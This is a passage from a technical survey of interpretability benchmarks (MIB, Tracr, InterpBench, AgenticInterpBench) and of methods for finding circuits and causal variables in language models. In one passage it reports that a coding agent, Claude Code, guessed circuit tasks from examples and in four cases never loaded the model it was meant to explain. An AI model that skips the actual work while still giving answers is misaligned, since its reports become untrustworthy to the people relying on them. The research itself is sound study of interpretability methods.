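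For most combinations, the private scores of the original methods are close to the public ones. The ARC Challenge set is an exception. In Llama-3.1, the CPR of EAP-IG-inputs fell from 0.98 on the public set to 0.31 on the private set, not far above the 0.25 of random edges. Plain EAP fell from 0.82 to 0.26. The circuits may have failed on new questions, which is the kind of failure the private set was meant to detect. But the CMD of EAP-IG-inputs was 0.22 on both sets, and the questions come from the same collection, so an error in the scoring or the tables is also plausible. No team in the competition submitted circuits for this set.

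The competition's results table lists five circuit entries and 11 combinations of model and task, but 34 of the 55 cells have no score. Arad and colleagues caution that an empty cell doesn't necessarily mean a method needs too much compute, since a team may have lacked memory or access to processors before the deadline. They didn't compare running times, so an ensemble that needs several methods and 1,000 training steps is judged on the same terms as a method that takes a few passes through the model.

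Missing scores also make overall rankings unreliable, because a method that skips the difficult combinations can have a better average. The leaderboard helps by letting users filter by model and task, then recalculating the averages. It also shows a combined score that passes each CPR or CMD through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, before averaging. This stops one very high CPR from dominating, but it compresses CMD even further. A perfect CMD of 0 becomes 0.50, and the random circuits' CMD of 0.75 becomes only 0.68.

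The competition had very few entrants. Two of its organisers, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, were also members of Nikankin's team, and several members of the ensemble team also entered the causal-variable track. A program calculated the scores, so the overlap needn't have affected the ranking. But because of it, only two research groups without an organiser took part in either track, whereas WMT benefited from wide participation.

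The tasks are narrow too. Every prompt is short, and the circuit scores compare the logits of two possible answers at a single position. IOI and arithmetic use templates, and all the MCQA questions are about the colours of objects. The ARC questions are more varied, but they are also four-choice questions answered with a letter. A method could do well on all of these tasks and still not help explain how a model writes a paragraph or plans several steps ahead.

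MIB also has no completeness score for its four ordinary models. Mueller and colleagues decided against ablating the circuit and measuring what remains, which is how Arora and colleagues estimate completeness. Ablating only part of a circuit can easily ruin performance, so a low remaining score doesn't reliably show that the circuit includes everything important. To cover this gap, they added a fifth model trained to contain a known circuit.

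### Use of MIB in 2026

Arora and colleagues chose RelP to find circuits made of neurons, and supported the choice by reporting that it was the best method on MIB for attributing a model's output to its components. Like EAP, RelP multiplies the change in an activation by a gradient, but it calculates the gradient on a simplified version of the model. This version holds attention weights and the nonlinear factors in normalisation and MLP layers constant at their values on the current prompt. RelP also halves the gradient where two signals multiply each other, so the total attribution stays the same from layer to layer. It needs one backward pass, compared with the ten that Arora and colleagues used for integrated gradients.

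This is how a shared benchmark should be used, since a research group could compare one part of its work with methods that others had already scored. But MIB's rankings don't automatically apply to the circuits that Arora and colleagues wanted to find, because MIB scores edges between components and ablates with counterfactual prompts, while they selected single neurons and used mean ablation. They therefore ran a separate comparison on subject-verb agreement, where RelP beat integrated gradients in almost every setting.

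*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that MIB and similar benchmarks evaluate only whether a method finds the right parts of a model. A perfect CMD on IOI would not show what each head does, and neither does the 87% for the original circuit. Automated methods increasingly find circuits, but people still do most of the explaining. The paper proposes a benchmark for language-model agents that try to explain what each component does and how the components work together. The benchmark is built on InterpBench, where the mechanisms are known in advance.

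## Testing methods on models whose mechanism is known

Researchers can build a model that runs an algorithm of their choice, apply a circuit-finding method to it, and compare the circuit the method finds with the known one. This comparison needs no ablation, so it avoids many of the choices that make faithfulness scores hard to compare. But it is hard to make such a model resemble an ordinary trained one.

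### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. Researchers write the programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Some operations work on each position in the text separately, as an MLP layer does. Others select certain positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

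The main example is the program behind the tiny model that Miller and colleagues tested, which calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with 1 and everything else with 0, and becomes an MLP layer. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. Together these two lines become one attention head. On the string "xacx", the model computes:

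| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable at every layer. The stream for this program has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input and one each for is_x and frac_prevs. Anyone who knows what each dimension represents can read the algorithm from the activations. Trained models probably store many features in overlapping directions, which makes them harder to read. Tracr also assembles its weight matrices from hand-written blocks, which leaves most weights at exactly zero. A method that relies on these properties could do well on compiled models but fail on trained ones.

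Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The program above still worked with six dimensions. A compressed sorting program also had almost perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs no longer closely matched the original's (average cosine similarity was about 0.8). The original used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, whereas the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single quantity. Even this limited training meant that the original program no longer fully described the model's mechanism. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement for interpretability methods.

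### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained new networks to copy the compiled models' circuits. They assigned each attention head and MLP layer in a compiled model to a component in the same layer of the new network, which also had spare heads with no assigned role. They then trained the network to do three things:

1. Give the right answers.
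2. Respond to interchange interventions as the compiled model does. If an assigned component takes the value it has on another input, the output should change in the same way in both models.
3. Ignore interventions on unassigned components. If one of these takes its value from another input, the answer should stay the same.

Suppose *H* is the compiled model, *N* is the new network, *v* is a component of *H* and π(*v*) is its counterpart in *N*. Let *u* be an unassigned component, and let *N*(*b*; *u* ← *s*) be the network's output on input *b* when *u* takes its value from input *s*. The second and third goals correspond to the losses

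Σ *L*(*H*(*b*; *v* ← *s*), *N*(*b*; π(*v*) ← *s*)) and Σ *L*(*y*(*b*), *N*(*b*; *u* ← *s*)),

where *y*(*b*) is the correct answer, *L* measures the difference between two outputs, and the sums run over pairs of inputs. The first two goals come from an older method, interchange intervention training. The third is the addition that makes the new method "strict".

An invented example shows why strict training is needed. A network has to compute 3*x* + 2 by adding the outputs of three components. The first, which is assigned to the calculation, outputs 3*x* + 2. The second outputs *x* and the third −*x*, which cancel. This network meets the first two goals, because replacing the first component's output with the one it gives for another input *s* changes the network's output to 3*s* + 2, as it should. But the other two components can still affect the output. If *x* is 1 and the second component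 takes its value from an input of 4, the output rises from 5 to 8, a change that strict training penalises.

Of InterpBench's 86 models, 85 implement compiled programs for tasks such as removing repeated tokens or detecting spam keywords, and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues evaluated the IOI model and 16 of the program models. They trained most of the remaining models with a revised procedure that intervened on a random selection of unassigned components at once, to make these components less likely to act as backups for each other.

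Strict training made the weights look much more like those of a normally trained network. For the program that counts "x", the KL divergence between the weight distributions of a normally trained network and the InterpBench network was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled model. The InterpBench networks also responded more like normally trained ones when the researchers ablated the parts that ACDC had rejected. But the normally trained networks learned the same tiny tasks, so they aren't much like language models either. The IOI model has 24 attention heads, while GPT-2 small has 144.

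### How well the circuit is known

Gupta and colleagues checked the known circuits by intervening on components outside them. When they replaced a component's value with its value from another input, no single component outside the circuit changed the answer more than 9% of the time in any model they evaluated, and most never changed it. Mean ablation gave similar results. But zero-ablating one component outside the circuit changed every answer of a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing tokens.

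The known circuits can also fail a standard faithfulness test. When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit at once, the models that choose between categories kept between 63% and 100% accuracy, but the model that counts "x" had 0%. Its answer had to be within 0.05 of the original, which is strict, but about 16% of the answers were wrong by more than 0.25, a large error for a proportion between 0 and 1.

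They suggest that ablating many components together pushes a network into unfamiliar states, but concede that the zero-ablation results may mean the circuits are "not entirely true". It is safest to say that researchers know how these networks behave under the interventions used in training. The finding that zero ablation misranks circuits on InterpBench is therefore weaker evidence, since training never set activations to zero.

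### Which methods recover the circuits

Gupta and colleagues evaluated each method by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen edge in the circuit a higher score than a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect method has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

ACDC did significantly better than EAP and the node and edge versions of subnetwork probing, which learn which nodes or edges to keep, though its advantage over the edge version was small. It did not differ significantly from EAP-IG (*p* = 0.10), but with only 16 models, this is weak evidence that the two are equally good. An earlier comparison on a few compiled and manually found circuits showed no clear difference between ACDC and the node version of subnetwork probing, so the larger set of known circuits helped distinguish them.

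The training may partly explain EAP's poor result. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients EAP relies on were very small in their models, possibly because they had trained the models until they reached 100% on the intervention tests.

MIB's fifth model is of this kind and implements a known IOI circuit. Mueller and colleagues scored methods by their AUROC on its edges. Arad and colleagues repeated some of these scores in their report on the 2025 competition, where random edges scored 0.44 and the best listed method, EAP-IG-activations, scored 0.81. None of the competition's entries has a score on this model. The table below sets the original results beside CMD on IOI in two ordinary models:

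| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, counterfactual prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
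| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Node patching with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Exact edge patching had the best score in GPT-2 small but the worst on the known circuit, where it did worse than random. Mueller and colleagues used few prompts for it, but that alone would probably move its AUROC towards 0.5, the score for random guessing, rather than far below it. Information flow routes, a method that keeps an edge if one component's output resembles the next component's input, had the same AUROC as EAP-IG-inputs on the known circuit but did far worse than it on the ordinary models.

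The rank correlation between the known-circuit results and CMD (where lower is better) is only about 0.1 for GPT-2 small but 0.7 for Qwen-2.5. The rankings on the two ordinary models correlate at 0.6. Without exact edge patching, the correlation between the known circuit and GPT-2 small rises to 0.5. The known circuit therefore isn't clearly less representative than another ordinary model would be. The table also can't show whether a disagreement comes from the model or the metric, because AUROC counts every edge equally while CMD measures the effect of ablating edges.

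On ordinary models, EAP usually did better with counterfactual prompts, which MIB also uses for scoring, than with mean ablation. That advantage disappears on the model with a known circuit when EAP is scored by AUROC, which involves no ablation. This suggests that much of the advantage came from using counterfactual prompts for both the search and the scoring. The evidence comes from only one model, and random edges scored 0.44 on it instead of 0.5, so a difference as small as 0.78 against 0.73 may be noise.

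Answer keys also let researchers train a circuit finder on examples. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network, which operates on nodes and their connections, to predict which edges belong to a circuit. They needed more examples than InterpBench offered, so they applied its strict training to 30 more combinations of model and task, but only eight passed their checks. On 16 cases held out of training, the network had a median AUROC of 0.946. Another method, fitted to each model separately without using the known circuits, scored 0.950, so learning from the answer keys brought no clear advantage. A network trained this way could also learn to recognise traces of strict training instead of circuits in general. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models produced by strict training.

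### Asking agents to explain the components

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026) presents an agent benchmark called AgenticInterpBench. It has 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components, and the original programs show what each component is for. The researchers left out IOI because an agent might remember the published explanation.

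An agent receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. It must label each component with one of five roles, describe what the component does, and work out what task the circuit performs. In the program that counts "x", for example, the MLP layer is an "indicator", which detects a condition, and the attention head is an "aggregator", which combines information across positions.

The role labels have exact answers, but the descriptions need a judge. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored the descriptions, and the benchmark keeps the lower score. On a sample of 10 tasks, these scores agreed well with human ratings, with a Cohen's κ (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.76 for component descriptions and 0.80 for task descriptions.

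The researchers also built an agent, HyVE, that observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and writes code to test it by intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to three times per component. They ran it with four language models:

| Model | Correct role labels | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
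| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The label scores are misleadingly high because 72 of the 163 components have the same role, "mapper". An agent that always chose that label would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions were much worse than the labels. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests but often failed to write code that ran.

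The task descriptions are a poor test of mechanistic explanation because an agent can often guess the task from the examples. The researchers gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, and it identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same language model. But it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the model it was supposed to explain. Removing the validation stage from HyVE lowered the share of correct task descriptions by 1 to 14 percentage points, so testing hypotheses helped, though only slightly for some models.

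The researchers also tried HyVE on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3 8B, a model that nobody had trained to follow a chosen algorithm. Human raters judged that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had explained eight of the ten components correctly, GPT-5.4 six, and Gemini 3.1 Pro one, although Gemini had the best description and task scores on the benchmark. Gemini often mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it. Ten components are too few for a reliable ranking, and the researchers had to construct the reference explanations themselves, but the result is a reason to be cautious about choosing an agent by its score on small artificial models.

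### Realism and certainty

A test model trained normally may learn a different algorithm from the one researchers expected, as the compressed sorting model partly did. Researchers can instead force a model to learn a particular algorithm, but the result may differ from ordinary models in ways that affect the test, as InterpBench's small gradients may have done. A method that scores higher on known circuits may therefore be better at finding mechanisms, or it may only suit the way researchers made these models. Models with planted hidden behaviours raise the same problem.

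Researchers can keep making the test models more realistic and check whether the ranking of methods changes with each improvement. InterpBench's models are already more realistic than Tracr's, and Gupta and colleagues suggest training each network to carry out many circuits at once. This is a reasonable programme, but researchers would still have no final check on whether the models are realistic enough, because there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

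Models with known mechanisms give the strongest evidence about how methods can fail. If even one circuit known to be correct fails a faithfulness test, the test can reject correct circuits. Success is weaker evidence, because a method that finds two or three components in a tiny network may not find the right ones in a model with thousands.

When a method is tested on models with known mechanisms, failure is more informative than success, but less so than Gupta and colleagues suggest. They call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis" and argue that methods that can't find circuits there won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. But a method may fail because of something peculiar to the test models. EAP did poorly on InterpBench, yet its circuits for IOI in Llama-3.1 had a CMD of 0.01. That score doesn't prove EAP found the mechanism, but it is a reason to find out why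 a method failed before rejecting it.

Method rankings are the least safe results to apply to other models. They are more trustworthy when results from models with known circuits and from ordinary models support the same choice of method, as they do for EAP-IG-activations on IOI.

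## Testing whether a method has found a variable the model uses

A circuit can show which parts of a model matter for a task without showing what information they carry. MIB's causal-variable track uses interchange interventions to test for that information. According to *Causal Abstraction*, an algorithm is a good high-level description of a network if these interventions affect the algorithm's output and the network's output in the same way.

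### Swapping a carried digit

Mueller and colleagues propose that a language model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to at school. Their algorithm has a variable called the carry, which is 1 if the units digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. The test takes two sums and swaps the carry between them:

1. Run the algorithm on 17 + 25. The units add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
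2. Run it on 30 + 47. The carry is 0.
3. Return to 17 + 25, but set the carry to 0. The tens are now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the algorithm predicts 32.
4. Run the language model on "17 + 25 =", and overwrite the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry with its value from "30 + 47 =". Check whether the model answers 32.

If the model still outputs 42, the overwritten part probably doesn't hold the carry. If it outputs 77, that part seems to hold the whole answer to the other sum.

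Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. Let *A* be the algorithm, *N* the model, *X* the variable and Π the part of the activation matched to it. For a set *D* of original prompts *b* and counterfactual prompts *c*,

IIA = (1/|*D*|) Σ 1[*A*(*b*; *X* ← *X*(*c*)) = *N*(*b*; Π ← Π(*c*))],

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. MIB also calls this score "faithfulness", although it is a different measure from the circuit score of that name.

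IIA should be compared with the score of an intervention that has no effect, which is above 0 because some swaps shouldn't change the answer. In MIB's addition data, half of the pairs are random, and about half of those have the same carry. The non-random pairs always require a change, so an intervention with no effect would score about 25%. MIB also computes IIA only on prompts that the model answers correctly.

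*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) points out that IIA uses only the algorithm's output after the swap, not how the algorithm produced it. A high score therefore can't rule out another algorithm that makes the same predictions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that several algorithms can fit one network.

### Distributed alignment search

A model rarely stores a variable in one neuron. Suppose it stores the carry in the sum of two neurons and something unrelated in their difference. The neurons' values are (3, 1) on the original prompt and (0, 2) on the counterfactual. Copying the first neuron's value from the counterfactual gives (0, 1), which changes both the sum and the difference. To change only the sum, from 4 to 2, the researcher has to subtract 1 from both neurons, which gives (2, 0).

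Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns such directions. It rotates the axes of activation space so that a few of them line up with the variable, then swaps only the values along those axes. If the columns of the matrix *R* are perpendicular unit vectors in the chosen directions, the new activation is

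*h′* = *h*(*b*) + *RR*ᵀ(*h*(*c*) − *h*(*b*)).

The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts *R* to make the model's answers after a swap match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version, Boundless DAS, which also learns how many directions to use.

DAS found perfect alignments in its first two experiments, with variables for whether two things are equal and whether one word's meaning implies another's. But the representation it found in the second experiment contained separate representations of the words' identities. A perfect alignment therefore doesn't show that the network stores the proposed variable as an indivisible quantity.

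### Changing one attribute of a city

RAVEL tests whether a method can change one fact about a city without changing the others. Suppose the original prompt is about Paris and the counterfactual prompt is about Tokyo. After the method replaces the country variable for Paris with the one for Tokyo, the model should answer "Japan" when asked for Paris's country but still answer "Europe" when asked for its continent.

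In MIB's version, half of the original prompts are about the swapped attribute and half are about another. Replacing the whole activation fails because it tends to change every attribute. An intervention with no effect scores about 50% because it gets only the second half right.

RAVEL's test is stricter than checking whether an intervention changes an answer, but it assumes that the model stores attributes such as country and continent separately. If a model computed the continent from the country, changing the country should change the continent too, and RAVEL would count that as an error.

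MIB's multiple-choice task similarly distinguishes an answer's position from its letter. In an example from Muratore and Mathis, the options are labelled X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. The counterfactual question has the labels K, B, Q and D, and its fourth option is correct. The model should answer "A" if the swap moves only the position and "D" if it moves the letter.

### Results on MIB's variable track

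The table gives IIA in Llama-3.1, from results that Arad and colleagues published after the 2025 competition. The first number is the average across layers and types of counterfactual, and the number in brackets is for the best layer. The last two rows are the competition entries.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Answer position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) |
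| Raw neurons | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) | 53 (74) | 37 (56) |
| SAE features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) |
| DAS with tanh | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) | – | 53 (65) |
| DAS with MLP and tanh | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) | 81 (94) | – |

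"Raw neurons" here means the individual dimensions of the activation, and principal components are the directions in which activations vary most. DAS did best among the original methods. SAE features did no better than raw neurons, and Mueller and colleagues had found the same in almost every comparison. Small gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better, because some averages in their preprint differ from the ones here by as much as 12 points.

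No method found convincing evidence of a carry variable, and in Gemma-2 all the scores were close to chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may represent it in a way that linear methods can't find. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer failure in four-digit addition. Boundless DAS used about half of the 4,096 dimensions, but its IIA was only 1.6% (one of 64 test pairs) in one version of a model and 12.5% (eight of 64) in another.

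*PLOT* (2026) located the carries in a small recurrent network that adds four-bit binary numbers, with average IIA from 77% to 94% depending on the version of the method. Swapping activations can therefore find carries in some networks, despite the low scores in language models.

### Whether the comparison with SAEs is fair

Mueller and colleagues accept that DAS's advantage is unsurprising, because DAS learns its directions from the algorithm's predictions, while an SAE learns its features before anyone has chosen a variable. The comparison between SAE features and raw neurons is fairer, because in both cases MIB uses the predictions only to learn which units to swap. SAE features had no advantage over neurons in that comparison.

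DAS and SAEs also have different purposes. DAS can only look for a variable that somebody has proposed, whereas an SAE might reveal one that nobody had considered. MIB's track fixes the variables in advance, so revealing a new one doesn't improve a method's score.

Still, the lack of supervision doesn't fully explain the SAEs' low scores. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations as a collection of regions, each with a centre and a few directions of variation. Its method learns the regions without supervision, then selects among their centres and directions the way MIB selects among SAE features. For the continent variable in Llama-3.1, it scored 81.6%, compared with 70.6% for SAE features and 81.1% for DAS. On the multiple-choice task, it scored 70.5%, far below DAS's 91.7%. The method's scores come from the validation set and the others from MIB's paper, so its narrow lead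 over DAS on continents means little, but its 11-point lead over SAE features is harder to dismiss.

Muratore and Mathis's method reduces the supervision that DAS needs. The researcher lists the possible answers and gives a rule for how a swap should change them, and the targets come from the model's own probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, the list is the four option letters. They report that the method performs about as well as DAS with the same amount of data and training. But the researcher still has to name the variable, and for the carry, writing down the two possible answers requires solving the sum.

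### The non-linear entry of 2025

One team, led by Lea Hirlimann, entered the variable track in 2025 with two extensions of DAS. The simpler one passes the features through tanh, a function that squeezes each value to between −1 and 1. The other puts a small MLP before the tanh:

*x̂* = tanh(*W*₂ GeLU(*W*₁*x*)),

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are learned matrices and GeLU is a smooth non-linear function. Arad and colleagues credit the team's gains to low-dimensional and non-linear maps. The earlier methods were linear: as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) explains, principal components, SAEs and DAS all calculate a feature's value by projecting an activation onto a line.

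Average scores on RAVEL in Llama-3.1 rose by 8 to 12 points. Scores on answer position rose less, by 4 points in Llama-3.1 and 3 in Qwen-2.5 with the MLP, and didn't rise in Qwen-2.5 with tanh alone. Tanh alone also didn't improve on DAS for the carry. On RAVEL, tanh with the MLP did no better than tanh alone, so greater flexibility can't fully explain the gains.

Arad and colleagues nevertheless ask for more controls, because a flexible map might compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

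### Why flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm

The main argument for this concern comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They replace DAS's rotation with any invertible map φ. The researcher applies φ to the activation, swaps some of the resulting values with those from the counterfactual prompt, and uses the inverse of φ to return to activation space. Sutter and colleagues prove that some φ gives a perfect match between any algorithm and any network, given five assumptions:

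- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
- Every layer's activation preserves all the information about the input.
- In every layer, some activation exists that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

To see why such a map can exist, suppose φ turns an activation into two parts and encodes the entire input in each. After a swap, one part encodes the counterfactual prompt and the other encodes the original. This combination never occurs in a normal run, so the inverse map can act as a lookup table and send it to whatever activation produces the algorithm's predicted answer. If the two prompts are the same, the swap changes nothing, which is why the network must already solve the task.

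The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn non-linear maps, using reversible neural networks. Their IOI algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or second name is repeated, and they looked for it in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

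The maps reached 100% IIA in models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn IOI after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map had almost perfect IIA from the start of training. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA followed the model's progress on the task more closely.

In a small network trained to compare pairs of vectors, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the first for two of the proposed algorithms. Non-linear maps did almost perfectly in every layer, so the results no longer showed where the network held the variables. But for an algorithm that copied the first vector, their IIA stayed near 50%, probably because the maps lacked the capacity.

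These results make gains from non-linear methods hard to interpret. The model may represent the variable non-linearly, or the map may have learned to calculate it from other information. The team in the 2025 competition used its MLP only during training, so if the map that MIB scored was linear, the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The gain could then come from better training, but IIA alone can't show which explanation is right.

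### Restricting researchers to linear maps

For this reason, Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps, which may miss variables that a model represents non-linearly. This may matter little for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cited non-linear representations in small recurrent networks, but reported no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable this way.

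*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also find false variables. Suppose one neuron encodes whether a sentence's subject is male (−3) or female (3) but has no effect on the output. A second neuron controls the verb. Negative values produce "is" and positive values produce "are". "The man" gives (−3, −1) and "the woman" gives (3, −1), so the model correctly outputs "is" for both.

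If we now swap the value along the diagonal between the two axes, the man's activation becomes (0, 2) and the model outputs "are". This is the result predicted by a false algorithm in which women take plural verbs, even though the gender neuron does nothing. The map has combined a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated one that controls the output. *Parasite Features* calls the result a parasite feature and proves that linear maps can produce one whenever the two directions exist and separate the activations clearly enough.

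The paper reports this false gender rule in Pythia-1B, and a more worrying case in Llama-3.1 8B. Rotations had failed to find the carry in two-digit addition, but a slightly more flexible linear map, which also stretches or skews two of the rotated axes, could control it. Removing those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%.

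If the dimensions had held the only copy of the carry, ablating them should have made the model fail many sums, since 45% of pairs of units digits produce a carry. The ablation isn't conclusive, because the model might have compensated with a backup, as GPT-2 small does when it loses its name mover heads. But it is still good evidence that being able to control an answer doesn't show how the model normally produces it.

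### Untrained models and false algorithms

A researcher can also run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. If IIA is still high, the map can't have found something the model learned. The IOI result with the eight-layer map fails this test, which would be a useful requirement for any non-linear entry to MIB.

It wouldn't catch every parasite feature, because training may create both of the directions that the map joins. A better control for the ones it misses is to search the trained model for an algorithm that it almost certainly doesn't use, such as the rule about women and plural verbs. If that algorithm scores as well as the proposed one, the proposed one's score is weak evidence.

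A low score on either control is reassuring but not proof, because the search may have failed for other reasons. The controls are most informative when they use the same kind of map, amount of data and training time as the main test.

### Testing on new inputs

A lookup table should fail on new inputs, and Sutter and colleagues found such a failure. When they trained a non-linear map for IOI on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. The perfect scores came from test sentences whose names were also in the training data.

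The test set therefore needs new content as well as new prompts, such as the new names in MIB's private IOI set. New addition problems are a weaker test if the map was trained on the same numbers in other sums.

Parasite features can also pass a test on new inputs. The false gender rule and the carry in Llama-3.1 both worked on held-out prompts, because the directions behind them weren't specific to the training examples. Testing on new inputs can reveal memorisation, but researchers need ablations and false algorithms to detect a general shortcut.

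In MIB's variable track, entrants upload their own maps and the benchmark scores them by IIA. A method could therefore reach the top of the leaderboard by computing variables that the model doesn't use. The organisers could reduce this risk by ranking linear and non-linear maps separately and by publishing each method's main result alongside its score on an untrained model and a false algorithm.

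## Training protocols and benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features did no better than raw neurons in MIB's variable track, but that result covers only the SAEs they tested. An SAE's features depend on how it was trained, so a poor result may be due to the training rather than to SAEs as a method. To compare two designs fairly, researchers have to train both under the same conditions and use a metric on which the better design scores higher.

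### The training objective

An SAE turns an activation *x* into a longer vector *h*, whose entries record how active each feature is, and then uses *h* to rebuild the activation:

*h* = ReLU(*W*_E *x* + *b*_E),  *x̂* = *W*_D *h* + *b*_D.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The first step is the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. The second is the decoder, and each column of *W*_D is the direction of one feature. In the basic design, training minimises

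*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the feature activations, and it pushes most of them to 0. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Newer designs control sparsity more directly. TopK keeps only the *k* largest entries of *h*, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch so that some inputs can use more features than others, and JumpReLU learns a threshold that each feature must exceed to count as active.

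A protocol for comparing designs has to fix at least:

- the model, and the layer whose activations the SAE rebuilds
- the training text, its order and the number of tokens
- the dictionary size, which is the number of features
- the sparsity level
- the optimiser, learning rate and batch size
- the random seeds, which set the starting weights and sometimes the order of the data

Training a larger dictionary on the same text takes more computation, so researchers comparing dictionaries of different sizes can match the training data or the computation, but not both.

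### What the open suites fix

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs to compare seven designs. They used dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, and targeted six sparsity levels from 20 to 640 active features. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with the same learning rate and batch size. Their table of settings omits the optimiser and the seeds, so repeating the training exactly requires consulting the code.

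In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of pretrained JumpReLU SAEs. It covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with dictionaries of up to a million features on some layers. Two groups that download the same SAE can discuss the same numbered feature, which they couldn't do if each had trained its own. In 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models.

A released suite gives researchers a common set of SAEs to study, but not a protocol for training or scoring a new design. It can also hide how much the features depend on one setting. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report that Google DeepMind's researchers told them every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Other researchers had matched features between these SAEs across neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose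 think their success probably depended on the shared seed.

### Proxy metrics

Researchers usually judge a new SAE by three quantities:

- L0 is the average number of features active on a token, E[number of non-zero entries in *h*].
- Explained variance is 1 − E‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / E‖*x* − E[*x*]‖². If the activations have a variance of 100 and the squared error averages 15, it is 0.85.
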